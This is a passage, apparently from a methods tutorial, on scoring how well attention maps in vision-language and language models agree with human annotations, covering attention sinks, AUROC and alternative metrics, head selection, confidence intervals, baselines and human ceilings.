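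Biccari and colleagues also stress how much rollout leaves out, including the value vectors, normalization and the layers' other processing steps. They use it to describe how attention spreads, not to explain the prediction. Rollout has a further problem in a model like Qwen3.5-4B, where most layers have no attention matrix to multiply. A few well-chosen heads are usually a better starting point than rollout for measuring agreement.

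### Matching tokens to annotated regions

The resulting scores belong to tokens, while annotators mark words, boxes or outlines, so for text the researcher has to merge word pieces. Suppose the model splits "cardiomegaly" into three pieces with weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and "heart" is a single token with a weight of 0.06. Adding the pieces gives "cardiomegaly" 0.10 and ranks it above "heart". Taking their maximum (0.05) or average (about 0.03) ranks it below. Adding is the natural choice if the score is meant to be a share of attention, but it favors long and unusual words.

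Images need a further step if the visual tokens don't correspond to fixed places in the image. They do in LLaVA-1.5, but in models such as BLIP-2 and the original Qwen-VL, the module between the vision encoder and the language model uses its own attention to mix patches together. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the two sets of attention weights. If the weight from the answer to a visual token is 0.3 and the weight from that token to a patch is 0.5, the token adds 0.15 to the patch's score. The patch's full score is the sum of these products over all the visual tokens.

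The annotation then has to go onto the same grid. A researcher might label a token relevant if the annotation covers at least half of it, which works for large objects but can erase small ones. A straight scratch ten pixels wide covers only 18 percent of a 56-by-56-pixel token, so this rule would remove it from the annotation. Labeling every token that the scratch touches keeps it but also includes a lot of undamaged surface. Alternatively, the researcher can enlarge the attention map and compare it with the annotation pixel by pixel. This preserves the annotation's outline, but smoothing between tokens adds detail that the weights don't contain.

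### Attention sinks

Attention sinks also occur among image patches. In *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to the same few image patches whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". The vectors for these patches had extremely large values in the same few entries as the vector for the start-of-text token, a well-known sink in language models.

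Sinks are easy to detect without annotations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues take entries 1415 and 2533 of a token's hidden-state vector and divide the larger absolute value by the root mean square of the whole vector. They count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. Removing the visual sinks barely affected the model's performance, so their high attention weights are a misleading guide to which tokens the answer depends on.

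A researcher can drop these positions from the map, but a sink may lie on the evidence. Peng and colleagues note that sink-like patterns do occur on relevant regions, so it is sensible to report how many annotated tokens the correction removes.

A sink outside the region of interest doesn't change which part of that region ranks highest within one head, because it takes the same proportion of attention from every part. But it does reduce that head's influence on an average across heads. *Listen First, Then Answer* (Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) found such a sink in a model that answers questions about speech, where each token of the system instructions received over 15 times as much attention as each audio token.

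How much sinks lower the measured agreement also depends on the measure. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so in an image with 240 irrelevant tokens, five sinks that outrank all the evidence lower it by at most about 0.02. A measure based on the share of attention inside a box can fall much further, since five sinks may hold most of the weight.

### Subtracting a generic map

Another correction compares the attention map for the actual question with a map for a prompt that could apply to any image. Zhang and colleagues use the prompt "Write a general description of the image." They divide the first map by the second, token by token, and call the result relative attention. *Thinking Without Images* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the second map instead, and sets negative results to zero when calculating how much attention falls on the evidence.

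The two versions can produce different rankings. These weights are invented, for a question about a street sign:

| | Question | Generic prompt | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner sink | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0 | 1 |
| Street sign | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 3 |
| Patch of sky | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 5 |

The sink has by far the highest raw weight, and both corrections move it to the bottom. Subtraction ranks the sign first, while division ranks the sky first because a small change in a very small weight can produce a large ratio. Subtraction is therefore less sensitive to noise in regions with low weights, but a sink whose weight varies slightly between prompts can still produce a large difference.

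Both versions work less well when the generic prompt also draws attention to the evidence, because relative maps show what is specific to a question, which isn't always what is relevant to it. If a photo shows one dog on a lawn and the question is what animal it is, the generic prompt will probably also draw attention to the dog. The correction then removes much of the attention on the region the annotator marked.

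Even after this correction, much of the attention can fall outside the evidence. On TreeBench, which marks the evidence for each question with boxes, Cai and colleagues found that 23.6 percent of Qwen3-VL-4B's question-specific attention fell inside the boxes, and 26.0 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much of each image the boxes cover.

The correction may also affect what researchers conclude about wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that attention favored the annotated box about as strongly when models answered incorrectly as when they answered correctly, and concluded that models can locate the relevant region even when they answer incorrectly. Peng and colleagues found that attention favored the box more when the answer was correct. Both studies used TextVQA, but Zhang and colleagues used relative attention from the start of the answer,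 while Peng and colleagues used raw weights from the end of the question. Either difference, or the choice of models, could explain the disagreement.

### Attention at the corners

Besides forming isolated sinks, attention is biased more broadly toward the edges of the image. Berger and colleagues gave four recent models 1,800 questions from Visual CoT and recorded the attention on each patch in every layer and head. They divided each area's share of the attention by its share of the patches, so a value of 1 means the area received attention in proportion to its size.

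| | Highest patch | Rest of the image | Outermost ring of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 1.87 (away from the border) | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 7.79 (top right) | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.64 (top left) | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 3.86 (top right) | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.29 (bottom left) | 0.95 | 1.18 |

In all four models, the patch with the most attention was in a corner, while the annotated boxes were mostly nearer the center. Berger and colleagues describe the boxes as human judgments of what matters for each question. That description is too generous for Visual CoT's reused boxes, but the difference in location is probably too large for the reused boxes to explain.

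This bias could lower AUROC more than a few sinks would. In a 16-by-16 grid, the outermost ring contains 60 of the 256 tokens. If many of them rank above the evidence, an average over all heads and layers could score poorly even when some heads reliably give the evidence high weight.

Berger and colleagues also tried to change where attention goes. Their training method, Self-Saliency, splits the model's written reasoning into steps and uses a separate program to find the objects each step mentions. It then rewards the model when attention from two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B falls on those objects. Across 25 benchmarks, the trained model averaged 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward. Rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the middle of the image gave 63.4, so moving attention away from the corners doesn't by itself explain the gain.

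Most of the change was in the text. The trained model's reasoning was shorter, averaging 150 tokens, down from 230, and the objects it mentioned covered larger parts of the image. To separate this from changes in attention, Berger and colleagues ran the model from before and after training on the same 200 pieces of reasoning. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention on the mentioned objects was 0.462 before and after training. Across all the heads in layer 22, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. Some attention in the rewarded heads moved away from the corners, but most of that attention went to other parts of the border.

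The model had mainly learned to write about regions it already attended to. A better match between attention and a model's own description therefore isn't enough to show that the attention has improved. This problem wouldn't arise with fixed human annotations, since the model can't change the annotated boxes.

### Choosing heads without inflating the score

Trying every layer and head and reporting the one that agrees best with the annotations inflates the score, because the best of many heads on a particular set of images is partly the best by luck.

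Suppose that none of a model's 1,024 heads is related to the evidence, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5, and that a head's AUROC varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaged over 100 images, each head's score has a standard error of 0.02. If the heads vary independently, the best one will score about 0.56 by chance. With 25 images it will score about 0.63, which might look like a modest success. Real heads are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller, but even when some heads are good, the top score still tends to be inflated by chance.

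The remedy is to choose heads on one set of images and measure them on another. Kang and colleagues chose their three localization heads on RefCOCO's training images, without using any boxes or outlines, and scored them on separate images. Berger and colleagues used labels to pick the two heads whose attention to the mentioned objects best predicted correct answers on Visual CoT, but they checked that a similar relationship held on a second dataset.

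Park and colleagues show how much tuning on the test data can raise a score. They use attention to help predict whether an answer is correct, and their method has settings such as how much of the image to mask. On the CVBench benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B's AUROC was 72.3 percent with settings chosen on a different dataset and 73.2 percent with settings chosen on CVBench itself. The 0.9-point gap is small, but they tuned only a couple of settings, and with a thousand heads to choose from, there are far more chances for one to score well by luck.

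When annotations are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the images into, say, five groups, chooses the best head on four of them and scores it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each group held out in turn and averages the five scores. All questions about the same image should stay in the same group, since their annotations may overlap. Every choice that depends on the labels should be made using only the four groups, including the layer, the reading position, the way of combining heads and any threshold for sinks. If the researcher picks the best of six reading positions using all the data and cross-validates only the choice of head, the score will still be too high.

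The five rounds may choose different heads. If they do, the average measures how well the selection procedure works, and the result may not be due to any single head. It also helps to score randomly chosen heads from the same layers, because a head can seem special when most of its neighbors would have done just as well. *Gaze Heads* used this kind of control when steering a model's attention, drawing the random heads from layers 20 to 35 so that they came from a similar depth.

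## Computing and reading the AUROC

Once every region has a score and a label, the AUROC measures how well the scores separate relevant regions from irrelevant ones. Among all pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant region, it is the fraction in which the relevant region scores higher. The AUROC is 1 if every relevant region scores higher than every irrelevant one, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the annotation.

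Suppose an input has ten regions. Annotators marked three of them, which have attention weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.06. The other seven have weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

| Relevant region | Irrelevant regions it outranks |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.15 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.06 | 4 of 7 |

The relevant region scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.762. This looks respectable even though the brightest region on the map is irrelevant. A person looking at the heatmap would notice that region first, but it puts only three pairs in the wrong order, one for each relevant region.

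### Ranks and the ROC curve

Counting pairs is slow for large inputs. If a researcher compares a map with an annotation pixel by pixel, 50,000 relevant and 950,000 irrelevant pixels make 47.5 billion pairs. Software usually sorts the regions from lowest to highest score and uses their ranks instead. With n relevant regions, m irrelevant ones, and R as the sum of the relevant regions' ranks,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{R-\frac{n(n+1)}{2}}{nm}$$

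In the example, the relevant regions have ranks 5, 8 and 9, which add up to 22. The lowest possible sum for three regions is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Subtracting 6 from 22 gives 16, the number of correctly ordered pairs.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve comes from signal detection theory. To draw it, the researcher gradually lowers a threshold through the scores and treats every region that scores at or above the threshold as highlighted. At each threshold, the curve plots the share of relevant regions highlighted (the true positive rate) against the share of irrelevant regions highlighted (the false positive rate).

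| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 0.20 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.15 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 0.10 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| 0.08 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 2/3 between false positive rates of 1/7 and 3/7, which contributes an area of 4/21. From 3/7 to 1 its height is 1, which contributes 12/21. The total is again 16/21. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence for medical images in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their setting, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also pointed out that the Wilcoxon statistic, from a much older rank test, estimates the same quantity.

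### Ties, low scores and undefined scores

A tied pair counts as half. If the weight of 0.06 in the example rose to 0.08, it would tie with an irrelevant region, and the AUROC would be 16.5/21, or 0.786. In the rank formula, tied regions each get the average of their ranks. Ties are rare among raw attention weights but common after some kinds of processing, such as setting negative differences to zero. Code that breaks ties by list position can produce a badly wrong AUROC. A map with the same weight everywhere should score 0.5, but it would score 1 if the relevant regions came last in the list and the code gave later positions higher ranks.

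An AUROC below 0.5 means that irrelevant regions tend to outrank relevant ones. On a single input this may be chance, especially if only one or two regions are relevant. An average well below 0.5 over many inputs is a reason to check for a mistake first, since swapping the two labels turns 0.762 into 0.238. If there is no mistake, the map reliably gives the evidence less weight than its surroundings, as can happen when attention collects at the edges of an image. Such a map still contains information about where the evidence is, and reversing its ranking would give one minus the original score.

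The decision to reverse a map's ranking should be based on inputs other than those used to score it. Suppose a useless map has an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across inputs. Choosing the better direction for each input would raise its average to about 0.66.

Inputs where annotators marked everything or nothing have no pairs of marked and unmarked tokens to compare, so they should stay out of the average. Recording them as 0.5 mixes missing scores with real ones. If 80 inputs average 0.80 and another 20 have no score, entering 0.5 for those 20 lowers the average to 0.74, though the attention map is no worse.

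### Same order, different weights

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Suppose the brightest region in the example is an attention sink, and its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.90 while the other nine weights shrink to a seventh of their size. The weights still sum to one and the AUROC is still 0.762, but the relevant regions' combined share of the attention falls from 0.41 to about 0.06.

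This invariance makes the AUROC convenient for attention weights. Scores are directly comparable between heads that put very different shares of their weight on the image. The score is the same whether the researcher uses weights, their logarithms or weights rescaled to a maximum of one, and nobody has to choose a threshold for "bright". A sink also can't dominate the result just because its weight is very large.

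The AUROC can't show how strongly the map favors the evidence. For example, *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) takes the predictions of DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look in pictures, and compares several maps made from them, each suited to a different measure. Two of the maps both score 0.737 on a rank-based variant of the AUROC, but they score 1.33 and 2.49 on normalized scanpath saliency, which uses the values themselves.

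A map can also rank regions well when its weights are nearly equal. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four image-captioning models and compared their attention with the eye fixations of 49 people on 200 photos. The two models that best matched the fixations by rank correlation spread their attention almost evenly over the equivalent of 195 of the 196 patches, while people's fixations were concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The order of the weights was informative, but a heatmap colored on a fixed scale would have looked nearly blank. Most plotting software stretches the colors to fill the range, which also hides how similar the weights are.

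### Scoring inputs separately or together

With many inputs, a researcher can compute an AUROC for each input and average them, or pool the regions from all inputs and compute a single AUROC. The two results can differ even when the AUROC for every input is 1.

| Input | Relevant weight | Irrelevant weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 five times | 1.0 |
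| A and B pooled | 0.5, 0.25 | all seven | 13/14, or 0.929 |

The pooled calculation compares the relevant region of B, at 0.25, with an irrelevant region of A, at 0.3. A's weight is higher mainly because its attention is divided among fewer regions. Pooling also loses some of the AUROC's invariance, because rescaling one input's weights can change the pooled score but not that input's own score. Here, dividing each map by its highest weight would raise the pooled score to 1.0.

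Pooling can also make an uninformative attention map score above chance. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a 10-word review with five relevant words and a 100-word review with ten. Every word in the first gets 0.1 and every word in the second gets 0.01. The AUROC is 0.5 for each review alone but 0.64 when the two are pooled, because the short review has both higher weights and a larger share of relevant words.

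Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, describe the same effect in a study of whether a language model's certainty predicts correct answers. In their example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once, and its certainty score is one for every answer to the first and zero for every answer to the second. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5, so the score identifies the easier question but doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. The effect was milder in their experiments. In all five models they tested, certainty was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at identifying correct answers to a given question.

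In a pooled AUROC, the share of pairs that compare regions from different inputs grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, it is 99 percent if every input has the same number of relevant regions and the same number of irrelevant ones. A pooled AUROC on a large dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether each map highlights the right part of its own input.

Averaging AUROCs computed separately for each input is usually better than pooling regions from all inputs, because someone looking at a heatmap compares regions within one input. Sen and colleagues compute their "behavioral similarity" score this way. The average counts every input equally, however many regions it has. Pooling makes sense if a system will apply one fixed threshold to all inputs, for example by flagging any region with a weight above 0.2. It can also include inputs where annotators marked nothing, since regions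 in those inputs can still be compared with relevant regions in others. But attention weights sum to one, so a fixed threshold is harder to reach in a larger input, and such a system probably needs a different score.

### Other measures of agreement

The ten-region example shows how other measures behave when the top irrelevant weight rises from 0.30 to 0.90:

| Measure | Original map | With the larger sink |
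|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average precision | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Hit on the top region | no | no |
| IoU, three highest regions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU, regions above the average weight | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attention mass | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Normalized scanpath saliency | 0.42 | −0.30 |

**Average precision** gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The researcher goes down the list from the highest score and, at each relevant region, records what share of the regions so far is relevant. In the example, the relevant regions rank second, third and sixth, so the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is their mean, 0.556.

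The gap between AUROC and average precision can be much larger in an image, where most regions are irrelevant. In the earlier example, five sinks outrank all the evidence in an image with 240 irrelevant tokens. If 16 tokens are relevant and outrank all the other irrelevant ones, the AUROC is 0.98, but the average precision is only 0.57. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar gap for methods that search a model's training data for the documents behind an answer. One method had an AUC of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.36 among its top-ranked documents, because it ranked the right documents above most others but often not at the top.

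Average precision is therefore a better choice if users will look only at the brightest few regions. DeYoung and colleagues use a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, for methods that give every word a score. The main drawback of average precision is that its chance level depends on how much annotators marked. In a large input with 5 percent of regions relevant, a random map scores about 0.05, and with 30 percent relevant it scores about 0.30. In a small input, the chance level is higher than the fraction of relevant regions. A random order of the ten regions in the example averages 0.45, so the score of 0.556 is only about 0.11 above chance. Because the chance level varies, average precision is awkward to compare between datasets, whereas the chance level of the AUROC is always 0.5.

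**Hit rate** is the share of inputs in which the highest-scoring region is relevant. It suits a tool that points to a single spot, and it is easy to explain to the tool's users. But it discards almost everything else in the map, so measuring it precisely takes many inputs. The ten-region map would count as a miss even if its next three regions were the three relevant ones.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the overlap between the highlighted and annotated areas by the total area they cover together. It is the natural choice if the final product is a box, an outline or a highlighted phrase. With attention weights, someone has to choose where the highlighting stops, and that choice can change the score considerably. In the table, highlighting the three highest regions gives an IoU of 0.50 for both maps. Highlighting every region above the average weight gives 0.50 for the first map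 and 0 for the second, because only the sink is above average there. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted span as correct if its IoU with a human span is more than 0.5, so even a score of 0.50 would fall just short.

**Attention mass**, the sum of the weights on the relevant regions, measures how much attention the evidence receives, which the AUROC can't. It is useful for comparing the same head on the same input, such as when checking whether a new prompt moves attention toward the evidence. But larger regions receive more attention even if the model spreads it evenly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) measured the share of attention on false claims in ten models' prompts and found that, in every model, the average share was higher when the model answered incorrectly. Because longer claims have more tokens, the paper included claim length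 in a regression before interpreting the difference.

Berger and colleagues used a simpler correction for the corners of images, dividing the share of attention by the share of regions. A ratio of 1 means that attention is in proportion to size. In the example, the ratio is 0.41/0.30, or 1.37, for the original map and about 0.20 for the map with the larger sink.

**Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS)** comes from research on eye movements. It measures how far the average weight on relevant regions lies above the average for the whole map, in units of the map's standard deviation:

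$$\text{NSS}=\frac{\text{mean weight on relevant regions}-\text{mean weight overall}}{\text{standard deviation of all weights}}$$

For the original map, this is (0.137 − 0.100)/0.087, or 0.42. With the larger sink, it falls below the chance level of zero because the average relevant weight is well below the overall average.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight measures for evaluating programs that predict where people look. They recommend NSS when it matters how much more important one region is than another, and consider the AUROC suitable for detection tasks. They also warn that AUROC scores on their benchmark had started to bunch near the top, making it harder to tell good programs apart.

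However, NSS can't detect a nearly flat map, because it divides by the standard deviation. If each weight in the ten-region map shrank to 1 percent of its original value and the rest of the attention were spread evenly, the map's NSS would still be 0.42 and its AUROC 0.762. Its attention mass would be 0.30, almost exactly the share that three of ten regions would get if attention were even. The nearly flat maps in Christian and colleagues' study also scored well on NSS. A study of whether attention is concentrated on the evidence therefore needs to report attention mass alongside a ranking measure.

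**Rank correlation** compares the order of the attention weights with the order of the human scores. With yes/no annotations, it adds nothing to the AUROC for a single input because it is the same number on a different scale. Its maximum also depends on how many regions annotators marked, so a perfect map of the ten regions would reach only 0.80. Rank correlation is more useful for graded annotations, such as deblurring maps or fixation times, because the researcher doesn't need to choose a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant.

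Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant regions as much influence as the order of important ones. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, compared the attention of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with human deblurring maps. Raw attention had an NSS of 0.485 but a rank correlation of only 0.015. Shen computed NSS from the top 5 percent of each human map and rank correlation from the whole map. Attention was therefore above average in the places people cared about most, but its overall order was almost unrelated to theirs. Reporting only the NSS would suggest much closer agreement than reporting only the rank correlation.

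For images, **shuffled AUC** uses locations that were relevant in other pictures as the irrelevant regions. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so most of these locations are central, and a map that always highlights the middle scores about 0.5. The metric is therefore useful for testing whether a map responds to the particular image. It is less suitable for testing whether the map matches the annotation, because it can also give a low score to a map that correctly highlights evidence in the middle.

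Any AUROC depends on which negative examples are used. For an attention map, the choice of irrelevant regions can matter as much as the map itself, because it is easier to rank a dog above empty sky than above another dog. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, methods that scored whole documents using gradients had AUCs between 0.30 and 0.50 at separating the documents behind a fact from decoys written to resemble the query about that fact. A researcher can test attention maps in a similar way by comparing the relevant object only with other objects in the picture, which is probably more informative than a more precise score against the background.

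The choice of measure doesn't always change which map ranks first. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked eye-movement models by several measures, and five of the measures, including AUROC and NSS, produced similar rankings, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.98. Christian and colleagues likewise found that five measures put their four models in mostly the same order. Choosing the main measure before seeing the results is still worthwhile, because with eight to choose from, a new method may look better on one of them by luck.

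### Confidence intervals

An average AUROC needs an interval that shows how much it might change with different inputs. A bootstrap is a simple way to get one. With 100 images, the researcher draws 100 at random from the set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher averages the AUROCs of the drawn images, repeats the draw and the averaging perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

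If the average is 0.74 and scores vary between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the intervals will be roughly as follows:

| Images | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.72 to 0.76 |

With 25 images, then, it would be hard to distinguish a mediocre map from a good one.

Each draw should be a whole image. With 16 relevant and 240 irrelevant tokens in each, 100 images contain 384,000 pairs. Treating these pairs as independent would give an interval of about ±0.001, which is far too narrow because neighboring tokens tend to have similar weights and one sink affects every pair it belongs to. Hanley and McNeil give a quick formula for the error of an AUROC, but it assumes independent cases, which is reasonable for patients but not for patches of the same photo. If a dataset has several questions about each image, they should be drawn together.

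When two maps are scored on the same images, a good way to compare them is to compute the difference for each image and put an interval around the average difference. Checking whether the maps' separate intervals overlap wastes information. For example, if one map averages 0.74 and the other 0.70 over 100 images, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the separate intervals may overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 0.02 to 0.06, which excludes zero. Christian and colleagues use a related test on their 200 images. They randomly flip the signs of the per-image differences 10,000 times and check how often this produces an average difference as large as the real one.

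These intervals account for variation across images but not across annotators. Covering both would require resampling the annotators too, and three per image is too few for that to be very informative. A bootstrap of the final score also doesn't correct for the bias from choosing the best head on the same data, though that bias can be small. Christian and colleagues estimated that it raised their rank correlations by at most 0.003, and different parts of the data usually led to the same head.

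### Other scores called AUC

Many papers shorten AUROC to AUC, but an AUC can be the area under any curve. Shen also reports a "deletion AUC", which tracks the model's confidence as the highest-scoring patches are removed, and lower is better. Raw attention gets 0.904 when up to 5 percent of the patches are removed. An AUROC of 0.904 would mean excellent agreement, but as a deletion AUC it is worse than the 0.855 of Shen's own method.

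Other papers report a genuine AUROC for something other than agreement with human annotations. *DUD* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, gives an AUROC of 0.741 for a score from one attention layer of Qwen-2.5-7B on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. This AUROC measures how well the score separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The units are whole answers, and no one has marked any regions, so a model could do well on this test even if its attention maps looked nothing like human annotations.

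The reference may not come from human annotations either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) examines attention in a recurrent network that compares pairs of sentences. Its ROC curve uses human highlights as the reference, but its table of AUCs uses a reference computed from the similarity between words in the two sentences. This reference is graded, so the paper converts it to yes/no labels at several cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 changes only which words count as relevant, yet the AUC of the model's attention rises from 0.34 to 0.52, and that of the human highlights from 0.38 to 0.63.

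## Baselines, human ceilings and published scores

An agreement score is hard to interpret without two comparisons. The first is with baselines, which are simple maps that don't depend on how the model processed a given input for a given question. An AUROC of 0.74 is well above chance, but a map that highlights the middle of every photo might score just as well. The second is with a human ceiling, the score that people reach when their annotations predict each other's. If one annotator's marks predict another's with an AUROC of only 0.78, then 0.74 is close to what people achieve.

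### Baselines

| Baseline | How to make it | What beating it suggests about the model's map |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Give every region a random score | The match isn't pure chance |
| Center prior | Average the annotations of other images | It reflects more than where evidence usually is |
| Foreground map | Highlight every object, whatever the question | It separates the relevant object from the others |
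| Another image's map | Take the model's attention for a different photo | It depends on this photo |
| Another question's map | Take its attention for the same photo and a different question | It depends on the question |
| Word-class heuristic | Score adjectives above nouns, and nouns above words like "the" | It reflects more than part of speech |
| Word-overlap heuristic | Score words by their similarity to the question or to a second text | It does more than match similar words |

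The random map is the easiest baseline to beat. Its average AUROC is 0.5 and its average rank correlation is 0, so there is no need to compute them. Other measures have less obvious chance levels. Sen and colleagues, for example, compared the words people highlighted with the words that got the most attention from a model, looking at the mix of nouns, adjectives and other word classes in each group. On 50-word reviews, the best model's mix had a correlation of 0.99 with people's, but randomly chosen words reached 0.85, because even a random sample of words from a review contains more nouns than superlatives.

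A center prior is much harder to beat. Suppose a photo is divided into a 4-by-4 grid of regions, and the evidence is in two of the middle four. A map that scores the middle four regions 1 and the other 12 regions 0 ranks each relevant region above 12 irrelevant ones and ties it with the other two. Its AUROC is 13/14, or about 0.93, even though the map is the same for every photo.

The best center prior usually comes from data. For each photo tested, Christian and colleagues averaged their participants' eye fixations over the other 199 photos in the set. If the tested photo were included, the prior would contain some of the fixations it is meant to predict.

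The prior should also come from the same task. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared people's fixations with points that Qwen and Gemma models predicted as places to look, both in free viewing and in searching for an object. The models' points were biased toward the center only in free viewing. People favored the center in both tasks, but somewhat less when searching, so a prior from free viewing would be slightly too central for a search task.

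Without a center prior as a baseline, a researcher can also choose the wrong part of the model. *Don't Blink* (2026) computes an AUROC for each layer on 100 images with evidence boxes, then uses a block of six layers around the best one. This method is sensible, but if most of the boxes are central, the highest-scoring layer may be one that favors the middle of the image.

Foreground maps are useful baselines because annotators mostly mark objects. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, a map that highlights the dog will score well for almost any question. Comparing the annotation with the model's attention map for another question about the same image tests directly whether agreement depends on the question. If attention for "How many dogs are there?" matches the annotation for "What color is the car?" as well as attention for the car question does, the agreement comes from something the two attention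 maps share, such as attention to large objects. Using an attention map from another image controls for patterns that the model produces on every image, such as heavy weights in the corners. The other-question and other-image baselines deserve wider use because they require no new annotations.

A map that fails to beat the center prior may still be right, because the evidence may be in the middle. In that case, agreement can't distinguish a model that found the evidence from one that always favors the center. Scoring the images with off-center evidence separately helps if there are enough of them.

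### Human ceilings

The simplest human ceiling is the average agreement score between pairs of annotators. For a split-half ceiling, the researcher randomly divides the annotators into two groups, averages each group's marks, uses one average to predict the other, and repeats this with new splits. Split-half ceilings are usually higher because averaging reduces the effect of each person's quirks.

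A score expressed as a share of the ceiling should start from chance:

$$\text{share of ceiling}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

When Christian and colleagues express an AUROC as a share of the ceiling, they first subtract 0.5 from both numbers so that a random map gets a share of zero. If a map has an AUROC of 0.65 and the ceiling is 0.75, the share is 0.15/0.25, or 60 percent. Dividing 0.65 by 0.75 gives 87 percent, which is much too high, since a random map would get 67 percent without the subtraction.

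Model and human scores must also be measured against the same reference to be comparable. On the 50-word reviews in YELP-HAT, attention from the best model scored 0.79 against the words that all three annotators marked, while pairs of annotators scored about 0.74 against each other. These scores don't show that the model beat people, because the unanimous marks are an easier target than one person's marks and nobody measured how well a fourth person would have predicted them.

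A model can score above a pairwise ceiling, because the ceiling only measures how well one person's data predicts another's. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the average rank correlation between the gaze of two people describing the same photo was 0.248. If the differences between people were independent noise, the average gaze of the other 21 participants would correlate with each person's at about 0.47, nearly twice the "ceiling". A model at 90 percent of a pairwise ceiling therefore predicts one person about as well as another person does, which is a good result but leaves plenty of room for improvement.

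Ceilings also vary between inputs, because people tend to look at the same place in a portrait but not in a crowded street. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains an image model to match human attention, computes the average correlation between annotators for each image and checks whether the model improves only on the images where people agree. It also divides each improvement by the distance from the old score to 1, which understates the gain when the human ceiling is well below 1. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 closes 11 percent of the gap to a perfect score, but 59 percent of the gap to a human ceiling of 0.27.

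When each image has its own ceiling, averaging the scores and the ceilings separately and then dividing is safer than averaging the ratios for each image. If annotators hardly agree on an image, its ceiling is close to zero, so a few such images can dominate that average.

### Early results on images

Das and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons with both baselines and a ceiling. They took attention maps from two neural networks trained to answer questions about images, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt). HieCoAtt produces separate maps from the words, the phrases and the whole question. The researchers shrank all the maps to a 14-by-14 grid and used rank correlation to compare the networks' maps with the human deblurring maps. They also tested a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, which predicts where people look in a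 photo when they have no question to answer.

| Map | All validation questions | After removing center-biased human maps |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Center map | 0.458 | |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

The attention maps reached about 40 percent of the human ceiling. The saliency model, which did not use the question, reached 80 percent, and a fixed central blob that used neither the question nor the image reached 74 percent. Das and colleagues suggest that these baselines score well partly because the question writers were looking at the photos and probably asked about prominent objects in the middle.

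Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with the center map. On the remaining questions, all four attention maps beat the saliency model, whose maps had a correlation of 0.877 with the center map. The researchers took this as a promising sign for attention.

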